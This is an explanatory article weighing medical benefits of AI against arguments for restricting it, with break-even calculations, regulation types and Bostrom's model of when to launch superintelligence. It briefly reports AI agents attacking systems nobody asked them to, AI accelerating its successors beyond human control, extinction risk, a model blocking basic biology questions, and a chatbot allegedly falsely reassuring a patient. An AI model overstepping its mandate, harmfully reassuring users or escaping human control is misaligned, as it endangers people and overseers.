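# Medical benefits as an argument against restricting AI, and how the safety of medical AI is weighed

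## What AI does in health care and what restricting it can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that reads scans, answers patients' questions, helps scientists look for drugs or writes up consultations, usually after training on large collections of examples. Governments already limit some of this software, and some people want further limits on the powerful general AI systems that more and more of it runs on. A common objection to such limits is that AI can prevent illness and death that today's medicine cannot, so any restriction that delays it harms the people it would have helped in the meantime.

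The "cost of delay" is the deaths and illness that occur because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. Whether it is a good reason to drop a restriction depends on how large the medical benefit is, whether the restriction would delay it, and what harm the restriction prevents. The answers vary with the medical use of AI and the kind of rule being considered.

### Four uses

Devices built for a single task have the longest history. A typical one takes one kind of input, such as a photograph of the retina, and returns one kind of answer, such as whether there are signs of diabetic eye disease. Clinicians in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already use AI to spot strokes and skin cancers early, according to the government release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which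 regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 of them in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most analyse medical images.

An authorised device may go unused. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) estimate that 90% of US health systems have some form of AI in imaging. They found much slower uptake outside imaging and the tools that come with electronic health records. They think the most likely reason is that the health systems that would have to buy the tools do not consider them worth the money, because training, upkeep and monitoring are expensive and insurers rarely pay for any of it. This matters for the argument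 that lifting restrictions would save lives, because lifting a restriction does not get a product to patients if hospitals have already decided not to buy it.

General chatbots and assistants are a newer use of AI in health care and have far more users. They run on foundation models, general-purpose AI models that companies build many different products on. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began letting American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT to ask, for example, how a new blood test compares with the last one. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

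Clinicians use these systems too. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* describes a 2026 survey in which 52% of doctors reported using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) every day. The share using it several times a day had risen from 10% to 38% in a year. Wolters Kluwer sells software to clinicians, and OpenAI's numbers come from OpenAI itself, so both companies have an interest in the trend. The figures also measure only how often people use these systems, not how often the answers help them.

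When people speak of AI bringing cures, they mostly mean its use in biomedical research, where the users are scientists and patients feel the effect years later, if at all. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Junevity, a biotechnology company where every employee uses ChatGPT. The company had identified 20 possible targets for Parkinson's disease, all of them proteins that switch genes on and off. Its staff had ChatGPT score the genetic evidence for each and return the relevant papers, which helped them cut the list to three that they are now testing in animals. Rob Cahill, a co-founder, estimates that the company's first drug candidate, for diabetes and obesity, is moving two to three times faster than is normal in the industry. Junevity is OpenAI's customer, so this account is not independent, and OpenAI itself writes in the same document that turning AI's ideas into therapies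 still depends on laboratories, clinical trials and manufacturing.

Administrative software handles notes, bills, schedules and insurance claims. Its best-known form is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University studied the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records on software from Epic, the country's largest vendor. Their paper, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), estimates that by June 2025, 62.6% of these hospitals belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were installing one. The gains so far look real but small. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites a study at five academic medical centres in which scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent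 on records, and clinicians who used them saw about one more patient every two weeks.

These uses overlap. Some scribes also suggest diagnoses, which is why Angus and colleagues put them in a hybrid category, part clinical and part business. Some scribes also run on the same foundation models as the chatbots. For example, a family doctor in rural Montana whom OpenAI profiles dictates to an Oracle scribe that relies on OpenAI's models.

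### Four kinds of restriction

A frontier restriction is a limit on developing or releasing the most capable general AI models, such as a pause or a mandatory wait. Suppose a government barred companies for two years from training any model more capable than today's best. Hospitals could still buy software that detects strokes, and its makers could keep improving it, because a single-task device does not need such a model. People who ask ChatGPT about their test results, and users of scribes that run on a foundation model, would keep the version they have and wait longer for a better one. The largest loss, if any, would probably be in research, from treatments that a stronger model would have helped find sooner.

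Product rules, by contrast, are requirements that a particular medical AI product must meet before or during its use on patients. Regulators describe evidence, review and monitoring as premarket if they come before a product goes on sale and postmarket if they come after. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that in the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show before sale that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. After sale, the maker has to report adverse events, meaning cases in which the device may have hurt someone. A premarket requirement delays access for every patient until the maker meets it, while a postmarket requirement lets the first patients have the product sooner but leaves them with the risk that nobody notices a fault in time.

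American product rules also leave out some of the software used in health care. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease, and some clinical decision support (software that gives information or recommendations to a clinician, who makes the decision). A hospital can therefore install a billing or scheduling system without FDA review, and relaxing that review would not make such a system available any sooner. General chatbots have also largely stayed outside premarket review. The Medical Futurist found no device on the FDA's list in September 2026 that used generative AI, so the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT about their symptoms each week are using a product that the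 FDA has never authorised as a medical device.

Some laws regulate who may use AI and for what, rather than the product itself. A law Illinois passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to use AI for therapeutic decisions in mental health care but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the state's licensing department, IDFPR. In principle, a therapist in Illinois may use a foundation model to write up notes, but the same model may not act as the therapist. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada. These therapy bans have little to do with AI used to detect strokes or AI used in drug laboratories.

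Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, does not require companies to get permission in advance. It restrains them through the fear of lawsuits, and it can apply to a product that no regulator has reviewed. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability (liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness), among other claims. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) summarises the complaint, which says that ChatGPT described his dizziness and swings in blood pressure as nothing dangerous, and that he put off treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. Besides money, Winters asked the court to halt the new health feature until independent auditors had verified that it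 was safe. Such an order would work much like a premarket rule, but it would come from a judge and apply to one company.

A medical benefit counts against a restriction only if the restriction would reduce that benefit. A stroke detector that saves lives in British hospitals is a good reason to keep product rules for stroke detectors quick and cheap to comply with, but a weak reason to oppose a pause on frontier models, which would not affect the detector. Likewise, a danger specific to the most powerful general models is no reason to delay software that reads retinal photographs.

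### Measuring benefit and harm

Software that screens for disease can flag a healthy person, which is called a false positive, or miss a sick person, which is called a false negative. For example, a program might screen 10,000 people for a cancer that 100 of them have. It might catch 90% of the people with cancer and wrongly flag 5% of the people without it.

| | Software raises an alarm | Software raises no alarm | Total |
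|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cancer | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Does not have it | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the program's 585 alarms, about 15%, concern someone who is ill, even though the program sounds accurate. This happens whenever a disease is rare, because a small error rate among very many healthy people still produces many false alarms. The maker can set the program to raise an alarm on weaker signs. Suppose it then catches 95 of the 100 cancers but flags 10% of the healthy people. Five more patients get an early diagnosis, but another 495 healthy people are frightened and sent for further tests. A better program can catch as many cancers with fewer false alarms. Angus and colleagues mention a bad one, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that went into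 use without a prior peer-reviewed evaluation and turned out both to miss many cases and to raise many false alarms.

Deciding whether the more sensitive setting is worthwhile requires a common unit for a cancer caught early and a needless biopsy. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They weight each year of life, from 1 for a year in full health to 0 for death, and add up the weighted years. Four extra years at a weight of 0.75 make three QALYs. In the screening example, if an early diagnosis gains a patient two QALYs on average and a false alarm loses a healthy person 0.01, or between three and four days of full health, then the five extra diagnoses gain 10 QALYs and the 495 extra false alarms lose about 5. The more sensitive setting then does more good than harm. If the follow-up test is riskier and the average false alarm loses 0.03 QALYs, the total loss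 is almost 15 QALYs and the same setting does net harm.

The weights are contentious. They usually come from surveys in which people say how bad they think various states of health would be, and critics object that the method values a year lived with a disability below a year lived without one. But counting only deaths leaves out pain and disability, and treats a death postponed by a month the same as one postponed by forty years.

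All these calculations also require a comparator, the standard an AI system is judged against. This may be the best clinician, the average clinician, or the care the patient would otherwise get. The program in the table misses 10 cancers in 100, which is worse than the best specialists if they miss 5, but better than ordinary practice if the average clinician misses 15. If nobody would otherwise have screened these people, the program finds 90 cancers that would have grown until they caused symptoms.

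Disputes about chatbots depend largely on what the chatbots are compared with. In OpenAI's data, seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and over four weeks in late 2025 more than 580,000 health messages a week came from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. For some of those people, the alternative was a long drive or no advice until morning. Winters's complaint is based on a different comparison, with the treatment he says he would have sought about six weeks earlier if the chatbot had not reassured him.

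## The argument that restricting AI costs lives

A complete version of the argument needs four premises:

1. AI will prevent deaths that medicine would otherwise fail to prevent.
2. The restriction will delay this benefit.
3. The deaths that happen during the delay count against the restriction.
4. More people will die because of the delay than the restriction will save.

If all four hold, the restriction causes more deaths than it prevents. Most people who use the argument talk about how much good AI will do and say little about the rest. But someone can believe that AI will one day cure cancer and still support a restriction because they think it would not delay the cure or would prevent something worse.

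### Who has made the argument

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, gave the best-known version of this argument in October 2023. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* asserts that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen opposed slowing AI in general rather than a particular bill. He did not estimate the deaths from slowing AI or from not slowing it, so he did not make the comparison that his conclusion depends on.

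Tristan Harris, who wants AI companies to slow down, describes the argument's appeal in *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*, from the Center for Humane Technology, which he co-founded. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and Harris's mother died of it in 2018. Harris says that if AI can cure cancer, then anyone who wants to slow AI down, even because of serious risks, "is essentially letting people die". Supporters of faster development speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. These people can't be identified, because nobody knows which patients a treatment that does not yet exist would have helped.

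*The Socio-economic Impact of AI in Healthcare* estimated that AI could save between 380,000 and 403,000 lives a year in Europe. MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical devices, published the report with the consultancy Deloitte in October 2020, while the European Union was preparing its law on AI. Deloitte took the effects that studies had found for separate uses of AI and scaled them up to the European population. Wearable devices, such as watches that detect an irregular heartbeat, account for most of the estimated lives saved.

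The estimate describes what Europe might gain if people used these tools widely. To work out how many lives would be lost because of a particular rule, one also has to know how much of that use the rule would delay, and for how long. On Deloitte's figures, delaying the whole benefit for six months would mean about 200,000 lives lost, and delaying a tenth of it would mean about 20,000. If hospitals had no plans to buy the products anyway, no lives would be lost because of the rule.

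In 2026 the dispute moved to "pacing", the idea that companies should deliberately slow the improvement of their most capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ravi Kumar S, who runs the IT services company Cognizant, argued against it in TIME later that month in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) went further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", a reversal of the title of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

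### "Statistical murder"

The argument is older than AI. In the 1990s John Graham, who then ran the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, and Tammy Tengs compared 185 measures meant to save lives in the United States, from medical screening to controls on toxic chemicals. The measures cost about $21 billion a year in total. Some cost very little per life saved, while others cost millions of dollars. Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 60,000 more lives a year. Graham called this loss "statistical murder" because the victims, like the people in the invisible graveyard, exist only as a number in an estimate.

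Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, later examined the 185 measures and objected that many of the regulations among them had never taken effect. Nobody was spending money on those regulations, so there was none to move to something better. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI, because a proposed restriction that never becomes law delays nothing, and neither does a rule covering products nobody was about to use.

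Graham's version is about money that a government could have spent better, while the version about AI is about lost time. Critics of slow drug approval had already made the argument about time, saying that patients die while a regulator reviews a medicine that works.

### An illustrative calculation

About 62 million people die each year. If AI would avert 1% of those deaths, a restriction that delayed the whole benefit by one year would result in 620,000 more deaths. The 1% and the one-year delay are illustrative, and nobody knows whether 1% is close to the truth.

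Supporters of frontier restrictions worry most about a catastrophe that kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation, meaning the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability. To find the point at which the two sides balance, divide the lives lost to the delay by the number of people alive:

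break-even cut in risk = (deaths per year × share AI would avert × years of delay) ÷ world population

The threshold depends on the inputs. In the example it is 620,000 divided by 8.2 billion, which is just under 0.008 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000. If the restriction lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than that, it prevents more deaths than it causes.

| Share of deaths AI would avert | Length of delay | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in the chance of everyone dying |
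|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 620,000 | 0.008 percentage points |
| 1% | 10 years | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 16% (roughly all cancer deaths) | 1 year | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 50% | 1 year | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| 50% | 10 years | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| 100% | 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

The last row sets a ceiling. Even if AI could end all death tomorrow, a delay of one year would cost 62 million lives, which is less than the 82 million that a cut of one percentage point saves. Anyone who thinks that a year's delay would reduce the risk by a full point should therefore accept the delay, however optimistic they are about medicine. (This counts each death once and ignores how long the people saved would go on to live, which matters a great deal if AI could stop ageing.)

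Supporters of faster AI are right, though, that a decade is a very long time to wait for a small reduction in risk. A ten-year delay that also lowers the risk by one point still saves 82 million lives in expectation, but it loses 310 million if AI would have averted half of all deaths in that time. The delay loses more lives than it saves whenever AI would have averted more than about 13% of deaths.

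Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for restriction, because people who die of disease are mostly old. If the people whom AI would save gain ten years each, and the average person alive has forty years left, the threshold in the 1% example falls from 0.008 to about 0.002 percentage points. Counting people not yet born lowers it much further, since extinction would prevent them from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that point about technology in general long before he modelled how long to wait for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Some supporters of faster AI object to counting future people, because they say nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years. They also say that AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, so the far future would not be empty.

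The threshold also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If AI might cause a catastrophe that kills 1% of people, the restriction has to lower the chance of it by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for 620,000 deaths. That is a hundred times the reduction needed if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

The benefit and the risk are probably linked. Nearly every account of how AI could kill everyone assumes it will be extraordinarily capable, and AI that capable could presumably do a great deal for medicine. People who think the danger is large because AI will be very powerful should therefore not choose the 1% row just because it makes the harm from delay look small.

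The weakest input is the change in risk. A trial can show whether a stroke detector saves lives, but no experiment can show whether a law has lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.008 percentage points. Some people think a pause would lower it by many points. Others think it would do nothing, in which case any deaths from delay would bring no benefit. A pause could even raise the risk, for instance by letting a less careful country take the lead. The calculation does not settle that disagreement, but it shows that, for a short delay, whether the restriction reduces the risk of catastrophe at all matters more than how many diseases AI will cure.

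Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people fear from AI. The Argument, an American magazine, published a reply to the view that AI is one more useful technology. Its writer is not fully convinced by the argument that AI could cause extinction, but thinks that possible damage to jobs, education and people's sense of what it means to be human makes AI riskier than any earlier technology. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people fear losing their agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer would not give these back. Someone with these concerns could agree that the deaths from delay matter, and accept all four premises, but still favour a restriction because people want more from a policy than fewer deaths.

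### Product rules need a different comparison

A rule that makes the manufacturer of a stroke detector test it on more patients is meant to protect patients from faulty products. The rule will not lower the chance of human extinction, so the deaths from delay have to be weighed against the deaths from faulty products.

Suppose that ten new products are ready for sale and a regulator takes six months to review them. Nine of them work, and each would save 200 lives a year. The tenth misses serious illness in a way that only careful testing would reveal, and 300 patients a year would die as a result. Without the review, doctors would take three years to trace these deaths to the product. Delaying the nine good products would then lead to 900 deaths, and keeping the faulty one off the market would prevent 900.

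Small changes to this example can determine whether the review prevents more deaths than it causes. If two of the ten products are faulty, the review causes 800 deaths and prevents 1,800. If only one is faulty but hospitals report problems well enough for doctors to find the fault within a year, the review still causes 900 deaths and prevents only 300. The case for a premarket rule therefore depends on how common faulty products are and how quickly anyone would notice them. A general estimate of how many lives AI will save doesn't provide either piece of information.

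### Harming and failing to help

Even if a restriction leads to deaths, the people who imposed it may not have harmed anyone, which is a further problem with Andreessen's word "murder".

Supporters of faster AI sometimes compare a government that pauses AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The patient dies of the disease, but most people would say the gunman harmed the patient. On this view, a government that forbids the search for a cure is like the gunman, but a scientist who chooses not to look for one is not.

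Those who reject the comparison offer another case, in which someone forces a scientist to retire early. This harms the scientist, but it does not seem to harm, in the same sense, the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have saved. They had no right to that work and could not sue for its loss, and most people would blame the disease for their deaths. The surgeon's case seems to differ because the patient on the operating table already has a claim to the surgeon's help. Force does not explain the difference, since a surgeon who chooses to walk out halfway through an operation also harms the patient.

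Those who argue that restricting AI costs lives answer that the right to sue is irrelevant. Death is bad for the person who dies whether or not anybody is legally liable, and governments should try to prevent it. That is correct, and supporters of the restriction can accept it. They object to the extra blame that the word "harm" implies, because people usually demand a much stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent a harm. If the deaths are a "cost" of the restriction, they still count, but its supporters do not have to defend themselves as if they had killed someone.

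The surgeon's case fits some restrictions better than others. A regulator who stops a hospital from using a finished product that would help its current patients is acting rather like the gunman, though the regulator may have an excellent reason. A limit on training stronger models is closer to the scientist's early retirement, because the treatment does not exist and nobody knows whether the model would have led to it or whom it would have saved.

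If harming is worse than failing to help, that tends to favour restriction. A company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, which looks much more like harming than like failing to help. Supporters of faster AI can avoid this result by treating all deaths alike, as the calculation above does, but then they have to give up the charge that restriction is murder.

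### A patient's case for going slower

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, hopes for delays in AI development even though she has a strong personal reason to want a cure for cancer quickly. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with the mutation get breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who also has it, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the article. Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, has written that AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%.

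One of Pierson's reasons is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has done best in fields such as chess, mathematics and programming, where a system can generate as much data as it needs, experiment freely and see exactly what happened. Cancer data come from laboratory work and clinical trials, which take time even with very capable software, and researchers are not allowed to experiment freely on patients. Pierson adds that researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize, has not yet transformed drug development. If she is right, the claim that restricting AI would delay cures is weak, because something other than a shortage of intelligence is holding them back.

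Her other reason does not depend on that. Pierson writes that she would welcome more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer, but that the same systems will affect much else and institutions are not ready. Her example is Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use it to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether.

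Supporters of faster AI can also use this episode, since cancer researchers lost access to a tool because of safety measures. They can add that Pierson cannot speak for everyone in her position. She may be able to wait for years, but someone with a terminal illness cannot, and might accept a much greater risk for a small chance of a cure.

A harder objection is that Pierson seems to think AI is too weak to cure cancer but strong enough to be dangerous. Both can be true, because many of the dangers do not depend on slow experiments. A cyberattack can succeed within hours, while a new drug needs years of trials. If AI's harms arrive much sooner than its cures, a delay now might prevent a good deal of harm and postpone few cures.

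### Too much regulation or too little

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people who worry about over-regulating AI have lost their sense of proportion. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than not stopping AI too much. Grace says the damage from too much regulation is tiny compared with the damage from too little, and that a badly designed rule will very often do nothing worse than accidentally slow AI down.

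Grace presents these as quickly written impressions and gives no figures. The calculation above supports her only if the restriction makes a catastrophe at least slightly less likely. A rule that slows down medicine without restricting the dangerous systems doesn't do that, so her reasoning applies to frontier restrictions but not to product rules.

She also rejects the fear that a pause would become permanent. She compares people who have this fear to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it.

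wolajacy gives a reason for the fear. In this account, AI advances because computer chips steadily improve and because investors keep putting in more money, and the money explains most of the recent speed. Investors are easily frightened. A pause could start an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up, and progress would then depend on better chips alone. If that happened, the delay would be much longer than the pause. Suppose a two-year pause led to a twenty-year lull, and AI would have averted half of all deaths. The cost would rise from 62 million lives to 620 million, and the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by 7.6 percentage points instead of 0.76.

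Grace is probably right that nobody would abandon a technology that could cure major diseases. But investors could still cause a lull by putting their money elsewhere for some years, and patients would die in those years too.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

Amodei makes some of the strongest claims for medical AI. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes a clip in which he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He made the promise to investors as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of what Amodei proposes but complains that he keeps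 opening his essays with AI's great potential and asserts it more than he argues for it.

On Amodei's own view, then, delay does great harm, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow down. In his September essay he says that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that it could therefore advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also describes how, that summer, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically powerful, if researchers spend it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

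The calculation is a rough check on whether he is consistent. If AI would avert half of all deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. To save as many lives as that in expectation, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.76 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is serious, and that two years would greatly reduce it, can easily believe the delay would do that.

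*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most capable models. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a full pause because of AI's benefits, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely.

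*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and has put off part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A drug researcher could use the new model during the wait, but the model after it would come later. These delays could add up, since five waits of 75 days come to about a year. If AI would avert half of all deaths, a one-year delay would result in 31 million more deaths, but only if every cure depends on the newest model and is delayed exactly as long as the model is.

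Slowing AI development might not delay cures. A serious accident could lead governments to shut down systems that researchers rely on, and avoiding the accident might save more time than the slower pace loses. Rao (2026) sums up this hope in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The hope is plausible, but nobody can know in advance how much delay an accident would cause.

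Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown, much longer than Amodei implies. He thinks it would probably also take an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short to allow such a delay. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the slowdown lasted ten years and AI would have averted half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 3.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Lifland could accept such a delay, because he does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2%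 could not justify a ten-year delay on those figures.

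## Bostrom's model of how long to wait for superintelligence

The break-even figures show whether a delay of a given length saves more lives than it loses, but not which length is best. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI safety a serious academic subject, has worked out the most detailed answer to that question. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the longest and best lives, and finds that it is usually within a few years, even if the danger is large.

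Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually kill them without it, and a successful operation would add many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

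Bostrom considers the question only from a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting just the interests of people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations does not make extinction any worse. He measures those interests almost entirely by how long people live and how good their lives are.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average without it. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

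If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because superintelligence would make people's remaining lives 35 times as long. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

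Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise at any extinction risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. In a footnote, he writes that x, the probability of extinction, can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would therefore score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would call the killing an atrocity. When a critic pressed him on this, Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

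### How long to wait

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, a third option is to launch it later. Suppose people have a chance m of dying in each year before the launch, and safety research reduces the launch risk p at a rate of k a year. A person benefits only if they survive the wait and the launch succeeds.

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is that some people die who would have gained from a successful launch, which is m × (1 − p). The benefit is the fall in the launch risk, which is k × p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

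k × p = m × (1 − p), which gives p = m / (m + k).

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 1/40, or 0.025. If k is 0.1, people should wait until the risk has fallen to 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes about nine years.

Bostrom's own formula is slightly different because it also counts the years that people live while they wait:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105, and the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

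The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
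| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a starting risk of 95% and a yearly fall of 1%, Bostrom's table has 14.3 years. That seems to be a misprint, since his formula gives 31.)

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, most of the risk is soon gone. If there is no progress, people die while they wait and the launch is no safer.

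In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch can come after a short wait, while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the chance that everyone dies is still almost one in five at the best time to launch, which amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is when that chance is 69%.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, but the real figure is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. The model's rate is too high at first because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. With 0.76% in the simplified formula, the best time to stop waiting is when the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes nearly 20 years from a starting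 risk of 50%. But the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best wait is probably between nine and 20 years.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

One of several complications Bostrom adds is a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth 32.6 years in today's terms, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The ordinary 40-year life is worth 18.2 years. The now-or-never threshold therefore falls from 97% to about 44%.

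Another factor is the quality of life after a successful launch. If life would be twice as good, people have more reason to hurry. This effect has a limit, because once the benefit is very large, the chance of getting it at all matters most.

Bostrom also considers that people may value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even though the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

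The next table shows the best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less to those who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

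These changes are modest unless safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the 3% discount rate alone lengthens the best wait from 14 years to 76. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short therefore depends on safety research progressing fairly quickly.

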